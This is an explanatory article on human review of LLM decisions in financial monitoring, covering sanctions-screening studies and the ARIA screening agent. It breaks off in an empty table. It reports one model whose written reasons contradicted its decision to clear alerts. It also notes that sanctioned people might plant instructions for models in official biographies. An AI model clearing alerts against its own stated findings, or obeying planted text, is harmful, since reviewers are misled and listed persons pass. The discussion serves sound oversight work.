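# Human review of financial monitoring decisions made with large language models

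## How financial monitoring works and why people review its alerts

Financial monitoring is the checking of customers, payments, trades and messages for signs of crime. Banks, payment firms, brokers and exchanges do it because the law requires them to, and market supervisors also do some of it. Software first flags anything that may break a rule, and each flag is called an alert. A person then usually decides whether to clear the alert as harmless or act on it. Most alerts concern lawful activity, so clearing them takes much staff time, and firms have begun to use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to read and write language, for parts of the work. An LLM can read the file behind an alert, judge whether the alert is harmless and write out reasons.

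There are four main kinds of financial monitoring. Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and the parties to a payment with government lists of people, companies and ships that a firm may not deal with. Names can be spelled in different ways, so the software also flags near matches. Many people share names, so the firm normally holds the payment until someone has decided whether the person is the listed one or a namesake. Transaction monitoring looks for money laundering in account activity over days or months. Fraud detection scores payments for signs of theft or deception, often in the seconds before the money leaves. The likely victim is often the firm's own customer, whom the firm can call to ask about the payment. Market surveillance checks orders, trades and traders' messages for insider dealing and manipulation, such as placing large orders that the trader means to cancel.

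### From alert to report

*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes in some detail the steps in handling a money-laundering alert. It is part of the manual that examiners use to inspect American banks under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). The manual comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal banking regulators agree on common standards.

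Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash into her account on each of four days within two weeks. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals split deposits to stay under that amount, a practice called structuring. A filter that flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day would miss these deposits. FFIEC uses this gap as an example of a badly set threshold. A better rule, which adds up deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 over 15 days, would raise an alert. Other systems, which FFIEC calls "intelligent", compare an account with its own history or with a group of similar customers, and adapt as data accumulate.

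In a large bank, a first-level reviewer opens the alert and compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer's trade, the cash it usually brings in, and any earlier alerts. The reviewer clears the alert if the sums fit a busy restaurant and otherwise escalates it to an investigator, who looks at linked accounts and due-diligence files and searches the news. The investigator writes up the findings with a recommendation, and one person or a committee then makes the final decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the report a firm sends to the authorities when it suspects financial crime. Small banks may give several of these steps to the same employee.

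A bank must file a SAR on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the BSA. The same test covers a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. The bank does not have to investigate or prove an offence, which is the job of law enforcement. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the software raises the alert. It must keep the SAR and its supporting documents for five years, and it may not tell the customer that the report exists.

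In its examination manual, the FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to test a bank's process more than its individual decisions. The manual advises banks to record the specific reason for filing or not filing, but a banner above the text refers examiners to answers that regulators issued in October 2025 for more current guidance on documenting a decision not to file.

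Alerts from the other kinds of monitoring end differently. After a sanctions alert, the firm releases or stops the payment and reports any true match to the sanctions authority. A fraud alert often ends with a call to the customer but can also lead to a SAR. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a firm that suspects market abuse reports the order or trade to the market regulator.

### Error measures and the base rate

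A monitoring system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert on lawful activity. A miss is unlawful activity, or a listed person, that the system or the reviewer lets through. Recall is the share of true cases that the system catches, and precision is the share of its alerts that are true cases. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful payments that trigger an alert.

An invented example shows why precision is so low. A bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are illicit. Its system has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

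| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Lawful payments | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are true, a precision of about 0.9%, so reviewers open about 112 alerts for each true one. Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of payments that are illicit, is very low. Wrongly flagging 1% of lawful payments therefore produces far more alerts than correctly flagging 90% of illicit ones. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%, with 100 true alerts among 10,099. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alerts and raise precision to about 8%.

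Review is a second filter, applied to the alerts. Suppose reviewers clear 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly clear 10% of the true ones. About 500 false alerts and 81 true ones remain, so precision rises to about 14%, while recall over the whole process falls from 90% to 81%. Reviewing alerts cannot catch the 10 illicit payments that never raised one.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here. A system that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99% of the payments. A human or machine reviewer who cleared every alert without reading it would be right 99.1% of the time and would catch nothing. Figures for an LLM that clears alerts therefore mean little unless they include how many true cases it cleared. Firms also use the term "false-positive rate" loosely. When they cite a rate of 95% or more, they usually mean the share of alerts that are false,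 which is 99.1% in the example, rather than the share of legitimate payments that trigger an alert, which is 1%.

Real firms cannot fill in the table because they do not know how many illicit payments passed unnoticed, and a SAR records a suspicion that a court may never test. Developers therefore often have to score a new system against the past decisions of human reviewers. The score then measures how often the system agrees with those reviewers, including when they were wrong.

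### Where language models enter

LLMs can judge the alert, gather the evidence and draft the report. Practitioners described the first two uses at a webinar on surveillance and screening run by the trade publisher A-Team Group. According to A-Team Insight's *How GenAI Is Reshaping Surveillance and Screening*, panellists said low-risk, high-volume items can be "closed by AI", while people handle the cases that need judgement. For these cases, the analyst works from AI-written summaries, histories of the people and companies involved, extracts from messages and digests of bad press. One panellist's team runs several LLMs alongside its senior analysts to find out where each falls short. The article does not name the panellists or give error rates, so it is evidence only that some firms work this way or are trying to.

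LLMs are well suited to drafting suspicious activity reports (SARs) because a SAR needs a written narrative, the only part of the form that sums up what happened. But a fluent draft can contain an invented detail, and the FFIEC warns that inaccurate information in a SAR can make later analysis difficult or impossible.

Some banks are more cautious about using LLMs. Osman Saçarçelik, who heads global anti-money-laundering standards at Commerzbank, told Ifrim (2026) that the realistic use of LLMs in risk-relevant areas is preparatory work, with experts verifying the output and staying accountable for the decisions. He listed regulatory research, policy drafting, risk assessments and reporting from structured data, but not judging alerts.

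The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British conduct regulator, found that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had both changed. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that generative AI, which includes LLMs, made up 56% of the reported systems. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate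 payments. It is debatable whether clearing a routine alert belongs with these actions, since it looks clerical but can be the decision that lets a payment go through.

A larger international survey, reported in Garvey, Zhang and colleagues' *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), points the same way. It found 71% of financial firms adopting generative AI and 52% adopting agents, many of them still in pilots. Fraud detection was the most common use in risk and compliance, at 58%, but that figure includes older machine learning as well as LLMs. The survey covered 350 financial firms, more than 140 vendors and 130 public authorities, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). Of the authorities, 31% were piloting or using AI for market surveillance and misconduct detection, and 27% for supervising firms' anti-money-laundering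 work. The FCA is building an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The headline results of the two surveys do not show how many firms rely on LLMs to judge alerts, because they do not separate that use from others.

### Why a person reviews the alert

The most common argument for review is that people catch unusual cases. Software measures how far activity departs from an expected pattern, and many lawful events differ greatly from that pattern. FFIEC mentions house sales, inheritances and gifts, all of which put a sudden large sum into an account. For a house sale, a reviewer can ask for the contract. Software can also miss suspicious activity that is normal for the account. A check-cashing shop normally withdraws cash to pay its customers. If one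 has deposited large amounts of cash for years, a filter built on the account's own history won't flag the deposits, but someone who knows the trade will recognize them as odd.

This argument depends on the reviewer knowing or finding out something that the system did not use. That is less likely when an LLM has already read the file and the reviewer reads only its summary. Panellists at the A-Team webinar worried that junior analysts lack the experience to question such output, and one called the model's errors "a very convincing hallucination". The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. To counter this, one panellist's firm switches the AI off at random, samples decisions afterwards and has second reviewers check the first. The experiments with fraud analysts, discussed later, test how well reviewers do in practice.

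Legal responsibility is another reason for human review, because a regulator cannot hold a model accountable. Legal 500 reports that the FCA expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator's position is that firms cannot pass their responsibility on to a vendor or a language model. This is a reason to make a person accountable for the system, but it does not by itself require a person to review each alert. A manager can be responsible for software that clears alerts on its own, much as she is responsible for the work of staff whose files she never opens. Some laws, including European Union law, do require human intervention in particular decisions.

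Review also leaves a record. Supervisors, auditors and courts may need to reconstruct a decision years later from its audit trail, which includes the stored inputs, the model version, the output, the reasons and what people did. When the FCA looked at firms' use of AI in 2026, it found gaps in auditability and documentation at some firms, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Software can log most of an audit trail automatically. A reviewer adds a judgement with reasons, which is useful only if the reviewer formed it. If an analyst pastes in the LLM's text and signs it, the file shows a check that never happened.

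Lastly, human review gives customers someone to appeal to. A bank that holds a payment or closes an account can harm an innocent customer, and the FCA wants consumers to understand when a firm is using AI and what options they have if it goes wrong. Appeals are limited in money-laundering cases because the bank is not allowed to reveal a SAR. The customer can complain about the frozen payment but cannot contest the suspicion behind it, so the reviewer inside the bank may be the only person who considers the innocent explanation.

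### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must make or approve a decision before it takes effect, as when an analyst has to confirm an LLM's recommendation to clear an alert. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself and can intervene. For example, an LLM might clear alerts itself while a supervisor follows the totals, samples closed cases, and can reopen them or stop the system. Timing matters because waiting a week to reopen a money-laundering alert may do little harm, but a payment to a sanctioned company will have gone through by then.

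Many systems mix the two through deferral, in which the system hands some cases to a person and decides the rest. Regulation Tomorrow reports that 55% of AI uses in the 2024 British survey involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, making a range of decisions alone but bringing in people for critical or ambiguous ones. Such a system has a human in the loop for the cases it defers and at most a human on the loop for the rest. Its worst errors may well be among the cases it decides itself, because it does not defer a case when it is confident in a wrong answer.

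If a person reviews every alert, the time required grows in proportion to the number of alerts. At ten minutes each, the 10,089 alerts in the example would take about 1,680 hours. Agents further increase the number of decisions. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". The FCA asks for meaningful oversight, not a box-ticking exercise. A reviewer with ten seconds per alert could hardly meet that standard, despite being formally in the loop.

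### Explanations, and what a demand for them may cost

To check a decision, a reviewer needs some account of why the system made it. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly. The structuring rule above is an example, because anyone can add up the restaurant owner's deposits and see why the rule triggered an alert. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after a complex model has produced its output. The method might, for example, change the inputs one at a time and note which changes affect the score. An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the output.

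An LLM's written reasons need the same scrutiny. Suppose an LLM clears a sanctions alert and writes that the customer's date of birth differs from the listed person's. The reviewer confirms that the dates differ, but the model would have cleared the alert even if they had matched, because it relied on the customer's nationality. The stated reason is true and relevant but unfaithful, so the reviewer can't use it to predict how the model will treat the next alert. Reviewers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the model again. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was not decisive on its own, though the model may have had several grounds that were each sufficient for the verdict.

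Saçarçelik told Ifrim that supervisors want to know why a system raised an alert in one case and not in another, and where humans oversee it. In the audience poll at the A-Team webinar, 82% named explainability and governance expectations as their biggest obstacle to adopting generative AI. Garvey and colleagues found that 78% of regulators rated explainability critical or important to their objectives, while only 37% of firms were concerned about opaque models as an operational risk.

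Review can raise or lower accuracy, because each decision a reviewer changes either corrects an error or introduces one. A reviewer who merely repeats the system's verdicts has no effect on accuracy. In the invented example, review removed 95% of the false alerts but also dismissed nine true cases. Whether that is a good result depends on what a missed case costs compared with an hour of an analyst's time.

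Requiring that people be able to follow a system's working also affects the choice of model, because it may rule out LLMs and other complex models. If a short set of rules catches as much crime, nothing is lost. If a complex model catches more at the same number of alerts, a firm that uses the rules instead will miss more crimes or raise more needless alerts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers discussions with regulated firms in late 2025. Participants argued that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms have an interest in lighter validation, but the difficulty is real, particularly with models bought from third parties. In the 2026 British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding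 for AI systems they had built themselves, and 24% did for third-party systems. Post-hoc explanations let a firm keep a complex model and still give the reviewer reasons, but they help only as far as those reasons reflect how the model produced its output.

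## Sanctions alerts: language models tested against matching rules

Sanctions screening involves deciding whether a name is close enough to a listed one to raise an alert, and whether the customer is really the listed person. Researchers have tested LLMs on both decisions, each time against the kinds of rules that firms already use.

### Fuzzy name matching

Most screening software relies on fuzzy matching, which scores the similarity of two strings of text, commonly from 0 to 100, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The simplest measure, edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Jaro-Winkler is based on how many characters the strings share and how many have swapped places, with extra weight given to the beginning. Other methods split names into words first. Token sort puts the words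 in alphabetical order, so a name given surname first still scores 100. Token set compares the words the names share, so a missing middle name barely lowers the score.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a working paper by two Federal Reserve Board staff members, gives an example of where these measures fail. "NPC International" and "NVC International" are different companies, but their names differ by only one character in 17, so their edit-distance score is 94. "N.P.C. Int'l" is the same company as "NPC International", but turning one name into the other takes 12 edits, so the score is 29. With a threshold of 85, software screening for "NPC International" would flag "NVC International" and miss "N.P.C. Int'l".

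Firms can fix the second error by stripping punctuation and expanding common abbreviations before comparing names, which makes the two versions of NPC identical. The false match still scores 94. Raising the threshold to 95 would remove it, but would also miss many listed people whose names have more than one spelling.

### Misses in current screening

The FCA has tested how well firms' systems handle such variation. According to its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 90% of the alerts raised in the tests correctly identified the sanctioned party when the name matched exactly, and 75% did when the name differed slightly, for instance by a minor spelling change. As worded, these figures measure precision because they are shares of alerts, but the FCA presents them as evidence of how well firms find listed names. Results improved as the tests went on.

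Some failures had simple causes. Titles and honorifics lowered scores below the threshold, some systems skipped one-word names by default, and very long names exceeded a character limit and failed without an alert. Several firms had to ask their vendor why a name had not triggered an alert.

In one penalty case, both decisions went wrong for the same customer. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the British Treasury that enforces financial sanctions, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a person on the UK's Russia sanctions list opened an account in February 2023 with a British passport. The passport omitted the person's middle name and spelled the other names using common alternative transliterations from Russian. The sanctions screen raised no alert.

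A separate screen for politically exposed persons, people who hold or have held prominent public office, did raise an alert, because the commercial list it used contained the passport spelling of the customer's name. The reviewer searched the news and learned that the customer had been sanctioned, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had since lifted the sanctions, when only the EU had. The account stayed open for another four days and received £75,000. The bank had not explicitly told these reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team.

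The FCA likewise names alert handling as a common cause of the breaches that firms report. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets bypassed mandatory escalation and missed a link to a sanctioned shipowner. Among firms with automated or repeat screening, 95% had found no true matches among their customers since 2022, so many analysts may never have seen one. Analysts make mistakes at this task too, but the tests of LLMs described below compare the models with rules and do not measure how often analysts would have erred on the same cases.

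### Language models as matchers

Allen and Hatfield had LLMs do the same task as the fuzzy methods and score from 0 to 100 how likely two strings were to name the same organisation or address. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the lists of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the American sanctions authority. They paired each one with an identical string, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a near miss that should not, which made 2,756 comparisons per model. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families.

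The fuzzy methods gave true variants and near misses similar scores. The LLMs mostly scored near misses below 10 and true variants above 90, so moving the threshold between 80 and 95 hardly affected their results. Averaged over that range, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy baseline and detected 11% more true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and detected about as many additional matches as the larger models did.

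The second figure depends on the baseline. The language models detected 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method on raw text. Expanding abbreviations and tidying the text cut that lead to about 17%, and combining several fuzzy measures cut it to 11%. A firm could therefore get most of the gain in detections without an LLM. The reduction in false positives barely changed, which suggests that the language models help most in telling NPC from NVC.

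They are also far slower. The larger models took three minutes on average for 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a model cascade, in which a cheap method settles the easy cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. The cascade works as follows:

1. If the two strings are identical, it returns 100.
2. Otherwise it computes a fuzzy score. Below 45 it returns 0, and above 98 it returns 100.
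3. Any pair with a score between those bounds goes to the LLM.

NPC and NVC, at 94, would go to the LLM. The cascade cut average running time from 180 seconds to 99, and to 49 with the fastest of the larger models, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Allen and Hatfield expect payment screening to need tiers like these because it must finish in near real time, whereas account opening allows heavier use of LLMs.

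The test data limit how far these results apply to a bank. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped write the variants and near misses. Allen and Hatfield reviewed these in small batches and kept GPT-4o out of the main comparison so that no model would be tested on examples it had helped write. Still, the variations one LLM writes may be easy for other LLMs to recognise, and people who evade sanctions may alter their names in other ways.

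The data also contain no names of individuals. Allen and Hatfield left them out because OFAC's lists hold many phonetic transliterations of personal names, the kind of variant that Bank of Scotland missed. All ten countries in the sample use the Roman alphabet, while the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. A name in Arabic script shares no characters with its Latin spelling, so unless the software transliterates it first, a true match would score below the cascade's lower bound and be ruled out before reaching the LLM. Allen and Hatfield also chose both bounds using results from the same data.

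Half of the test pairs were true matches. In a bank, the share is far lower, so precision would be much lower too. Comparing strings also cannot distinguish between two people with the same name.

Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, gave the models whole records instead of only names. These records can include dates of birth, identity numbers and relatives. OpenSanctions merges sanctions lists and other watchlists into an open database, and its analysts judge which records describe the same person or organisation. The benchmark contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. In one pair, two men called Khalid Mehmood appear on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They are different people, with different identity numbers and fathers' names, but OpenSanctions' own rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

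That matcher combines 18 features, such as name similarity and agreement between dates. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 91.3%. GPT-4o scored 99.0%, and a DeepSeek model small enough for a firm to run itself scored 98.2%.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed sanctions target usually costs a bank far more than a needless alert. The two parts look quite different when separated:

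| Matcher | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% |

The rule-based matcher had slightly better recall than GPT-4o and much better recall than Claude Opus 4.5, because OpenSanctions deliberately sets a low threshold and leaves analysts to weed out the false matches. The LLMs had better precision. When they missed a match, it was usually because the names were in different scripts or the records differed trivially, such as by a date that was off by one. The prompt may have contributed to the date errors, since it told the models to look for conflicts between the records.

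The absolute scores also overstate performance. About a third of the pairs are matches that the database created automatically when analysts merged related records. Overall, 77% of the pairs are matches, so answering "match" every time would give an F1 of 87%.

### Clearing alerts under a written policy

An analyst who clears alerts does a slightly different job from a matcher. The analyst applies a bank's policy, which normally tells staff to escalate when in doubt. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested language models on this job in a pre-registered experiment, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data. Huyut works for a Turkish bank. Turkish rules require banks to keep their main systems in the country and restrict sending personal data abroad, so the test used open-weight models, which a bank can download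 and run itself.

The watchlist had 7,103 entries for individuals, taken from the UK and EU sanctions lists. Huyut generated 12,200 synthetic customers to screen against it. Of these, 1,200 were listed people whose names appeared exactly as listed, as an alias, in a Turkish spelling, in a different word order or with typing errors. Half of the listed people had a date of birth that matched the list, and half had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 were not on the watchlist. They included namesakes born at least five years before or after the listed person, and people with the listed person's date of birth and a different but similar-looking family name.

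A fuzzy screen with a threshold of 85 raised 5,823 alerts. The models and rules then applied a 291-word policy that allows an alert to be cleared only on clear evidence that the date of birth conflicts with every date on the list or that the name is a different one. Small date discrepancies do not count as conflicts, and changes of spelling, transliteration or word order do not make a different name. A difference in nationality is not enough to clear an alert.

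Huyut compared three models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B) with three rules. One rule escalated everything, and another escalated only exact date matches. The third, the policy date rule, applied the policy's date clause and cleared only customers whose dates conflicted. The table gives the results for listed people who had raised an alert, with and without some faulty test cases.

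| Method | Listed people cleared, all cases | Listed people cleared, faulty cases excluded | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0.0% | 0 of 1,097 | 135.5 |
| Exact date matches only | 49.1% | – | 24.4 |
| Policy date rule | 1.8% | 0 of 1,097 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 21 of 1,097 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 24 of 1,097 | 7.0 |
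| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 17 of 1,097 | 0.6 |

The language models saved reviewers work by escalating fewer innocent customers. The policy date rule escalated 298, compared with 206 for DeepSeek, 86 for Qwen and 7 for Gemma. Most of the difference came from customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different surname. A date rule cannot clear these customers, and a fuzzy matching score cannot distinguish a different surname from another spelling of the same one.

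A model passed the safety test if its miss rate exceeded the policy date rule's by less than 2 percentage points, measured at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. All three models passed.

Huyut then investigated the rule's misses. There should have been none, because the data was not supposed to contain any listed person with a conflicting birth date. The fault was in the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, it sometimes changed one digit of the day, and when the result was 0 or above 28, it set the day to 18 instead. A birthday on 30 March could become 18 March, which the policy treats as a conflict.

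This error affected 21 listed customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert. The rule cleared all 20, as the policy required, but the test counted each clearance as a missed listed person. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19. These escalations broke the policy, but the test counted them as successes. The error made the rule look about as unsafe as the models.

Once Huyut excluded the 21 customers, the rule missed nobody. The models' miss rates were 1.6 to 2.2 points above the rule's, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals were 2.5 to 3.2 points above it, so no model passed. Two of the three estimates were still just under the margin, so this does not prove that the models are worse than the margin allows. Huyut also excluded the faulty customers after seeing the results and did not regenerate them. Even so, the original pass no longer counts as evidence of safety.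 Two faulty customers had already turned up in the pilot, where they raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, and Huyut did not investigate at the time.

The rule's perfect score should also be read with some caution because, apart from the faulty cases, every listed person in the test had a date of birth that the policy accepts as compatible. A real sanctions target might give a false date, or the list might record a wrong one, and the rule would then clear that person every time.

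The fuzzy screen missed more listed people than any of the models. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, because it found only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names and 90.5% of those with Turkish versions of Cyrillic names. Huyut added a search based on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that related names lie close together, even in different scripts. This raised the figures to 74% and 96%, but also produced about 1,560 more alerts.

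### How each model missed listed people

With the faulty cases excluded, 18 of DeepSeek's 21 misses came from treating a date as a conflict. Nearly all of its misses involved small discrepancies that the policy explicitly requires it to ignore. Smith and colleagues had found the same pattern in their benchmark. In 11 of its 17 misses, Gemma treated a typing variant or a change of word order as a different name, and in the other 6 it treated a date as a conflict.

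Qwen's misses were stranger. In 17 of 24 cases, it correctly wrote that the name was a variant and the date compatible, but cleared the alert anyway. Those findings required escalation, so they cannot have been a faithful explanation of the decision. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have found no error. Software can easily catch these misses by comparing the model's stated findings with its decision and escalating the alert whenever they disagree.

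Accurate reasons are therefore weak evidence of safe decisions. All three models correctly stated the status of the date in over 98% of alerts, which is good for a language model, but a few lines of ordinary code make the same comparison without error.

### A rule for dates and a model for names

Huyut suggests splitting the decision so that a rule compares the dates and the model judges only the name. The model could clear an alert on the name alone only if it was confident and the name was not a near-transliteration. This assumes that the model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A person would review every other doubtful name.

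Huyut did not test this design, but the counts allow a rough estimate of its effect. If the date rule prevented every miss that a model attributed to a date, and a consistency check caught Qwen's 17 contradictory decisions, DeepSeek would have 3 misses left, Qwen 1 and Gemma 11. This estimate is optimistic, because a model given the correct date status might still clear the alert for another reason.

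A date rule also needs usable dates. The FCA found that some firms' customer records had missing, incomplete or placeholder dates of birth. If a bank enters 1 January 1900 for unknown birthdays, a naive rule will find a conflict with every listed person and clear all of those customers' alerts. The rule has to treat such dates as unknown and leave the alert open. Companies and ships have no date of birth, so they would need a different check, such as a registration number.

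A second model can also check name judgements. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes how the organisation uses two LLMs to merge duplicate records in its database. One acts as the analyst, and the other acts as a senior reviewer who looks for reasons to distrust the proposed decision. If they disagree, the records go to a person. In one case, the analyst model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name, birth month and ethnicity matched. The reviewer model objected because one record listed him in the delegation for Ningxia and the other in the delegation for Gansu, a different region.

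OpenSanctions reports useful catches but no error rates, and merging records has lower stakes than clearing a bank's alerts. If two models make the same mistake, they will agree and nobody will review the decision. In Huyut's test, DeepSeek erred mostly on dates and Gemma mostly on names, so pairing them might catch many misses, but Huyut does not report how many listed people both models cleared.

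Pairing the models also adds work. If a bank cleared a customer only when both DeepSeek and Gemma did, it would escalate between 206 and 213 innocent customers, because DeepSeek escalated 206 by itself. That is fewer than the date rule's 298, but it loses nearly all of the reduction that Gemma achieved alone.

Letting models read more than names and dates also has risks. The two regional delegations appeared in biographical text, which a rule that matches only names and dates would have ignored. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually plant instructions for language models in an official biography, such as a sentence declaring that a minister has never laundered money. A sanctions target who can influence such pages could help write the text that a model uses to clear the alert.

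### Reviewing what the model clears

When the model wrongly escalates an alert, an investigator loses some time but will probably notice the error, whereas a wrongly cleared alert lets the listed person through. Huyut therefore argues that reviewers should draw their samples from the cleared alerts. The more alerts a model clears, the fewer decisions a person sees, which may also matter under the European Union's coming duty of meaningful human intervention. Supervisors ask for broadly similar checks. The FCA counts periodic quality assurance of alert investigations as good practice, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's slides *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026) list quality-assurance checks and explainable logic among their points on AI in sanctions screening.

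Random sampling is a poor way to find rare misses. Suppose a model clears 10,000 alerts, 2 of which are true matches, and a reviewer checks a random 5%, or 500 alerts. Each true match has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that both are left out is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), and the chance that the sample contains at least one is only about 10%. To have an even chance of including at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 29% of the cleared alerts, and for a 95% chance, about 78%. The reviewer would still have to recognise the match.

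Finding no true matches in a sample is not very reassuring either. If the 10,000 cleared alerts included 58 true matches, a 5% sample would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

Reviewers can do better by checking alerts where misses are likely. Suppose the date rule cleared 9,600 of the alerts and the model cleared the other 400 because it judged the names to be different. If both true matches are among the 400, checking all 400 takes less time than the random sample and lets a reviewer see both matches. But a miss caused by a placeholder date would be among the 9,600, so the bank still needs to check some of those at random.

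A bank can also measure the miss rate directly by adding invented customers to the queue, with listed names in altered spellings. If the model misses 2% of such cases, 1,000 of them should produce about 20 wrongly cleared alerts, enough to estimate the rate roughly and see what kind of error the model makes. The estimate is reliable only if the invented cases are sound. The bank should therefore run a simple rule on the same cases and find the cause of any the rule misses before trusting the comparison. Huyut found the 21 faulty customers this way.

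## TikTok Pay: a screening agent that asks experts for help

Huyut's untested design for sanctions alerts would let a language model clear an alert on the name alone if the model was confident. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening system that uses confidence in a similar way, the Adaptive Reflective Interactive Agent (ARIA). Researchers at the National University of Singapore and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built it.

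ARIA screens people who apply for an account with TikTok Pay, TikTok's payment service. A search of watchlists returns entries with details similar to the applicant's. ARIA compares the applicant with each entry and labels the pair a match or a non-match. A match typically stops the account from opening. Compliance staff previously judged every case, taking about 12 minutes on each.

### From first judgement to stored rule

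ARIA handles a case in five steps:

1. **First judgement.** An LLM reads the two records along with relevant entries from a store of rules and past cases. It produces a verdict and its reasons.
2. **Self-questioning.** A prompt has the model answer set questions about the verdict: what evidence supports it, what it assumes, whether the store holds a rule that covers the case, and how similar cases ended.
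3. **Confidence label.** From those answers, the model rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. **Query.** If the label is moderate or low and the query budget has not run out, ARIA sends a compliance expert a specific question, together with the self-questioning. Otherwise the verdict stands.
5. **Update.** ARIA extracts rules and examples from the expert's reply, dates them and compares them with similar entries in the store. It marks an old entry "superseded" if the new one replaces it and "potentially outdated" if the two conflict less clearly. It can also ask the expert to clarify.

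In one worked example with fictional data, the applicant is Siti Aishah binti Hamid, born on 12 May 1985. The watchlist includes Aishah Hamid, a politically exposed person born in May 1985, but doesn't give the day. The model flags a potential match with only moderate confidence because no stored rule covers a missing day of birth for this class of person. The expert confirms the match and explains that month and year are enough when the name and nationality agree. ARIA stores the explanation and marks an older rule, which required an exact date, as superseded.

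When a new case arrives, ARIA ranks stored entries by multiplying their scores for validity, recency and relevance. A superseded entry has a validity of zero, so it drops out. The recency score decays exponentially from when an expert last confirmed the entry, so a correct rule loses weight if nobody confirms it again.

The dates and the links between old and new entries help an auditor work out which guidance applied on a given day. But a single expert reply can change every later decision of the same kind. He et al. acknowledge that wrong or inconsistent expert feedback could harm performance. A firm could reduce this risk by having a second person approve any reply that replaces a rule.

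### The test on 11,846 cases

He and colleagues ran ARIA on 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which 156 were true matches. Members of TikTok's compliance teams answered its queries. The paper reports sensitivity (recall) and specificity, the share of non-matches that the system labels correctly. The table gives results with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The last two columns show approximate numbers of cases, calculated from the published rates.

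| Method | Expert queries | Sensitivity | Specificity | Matches missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
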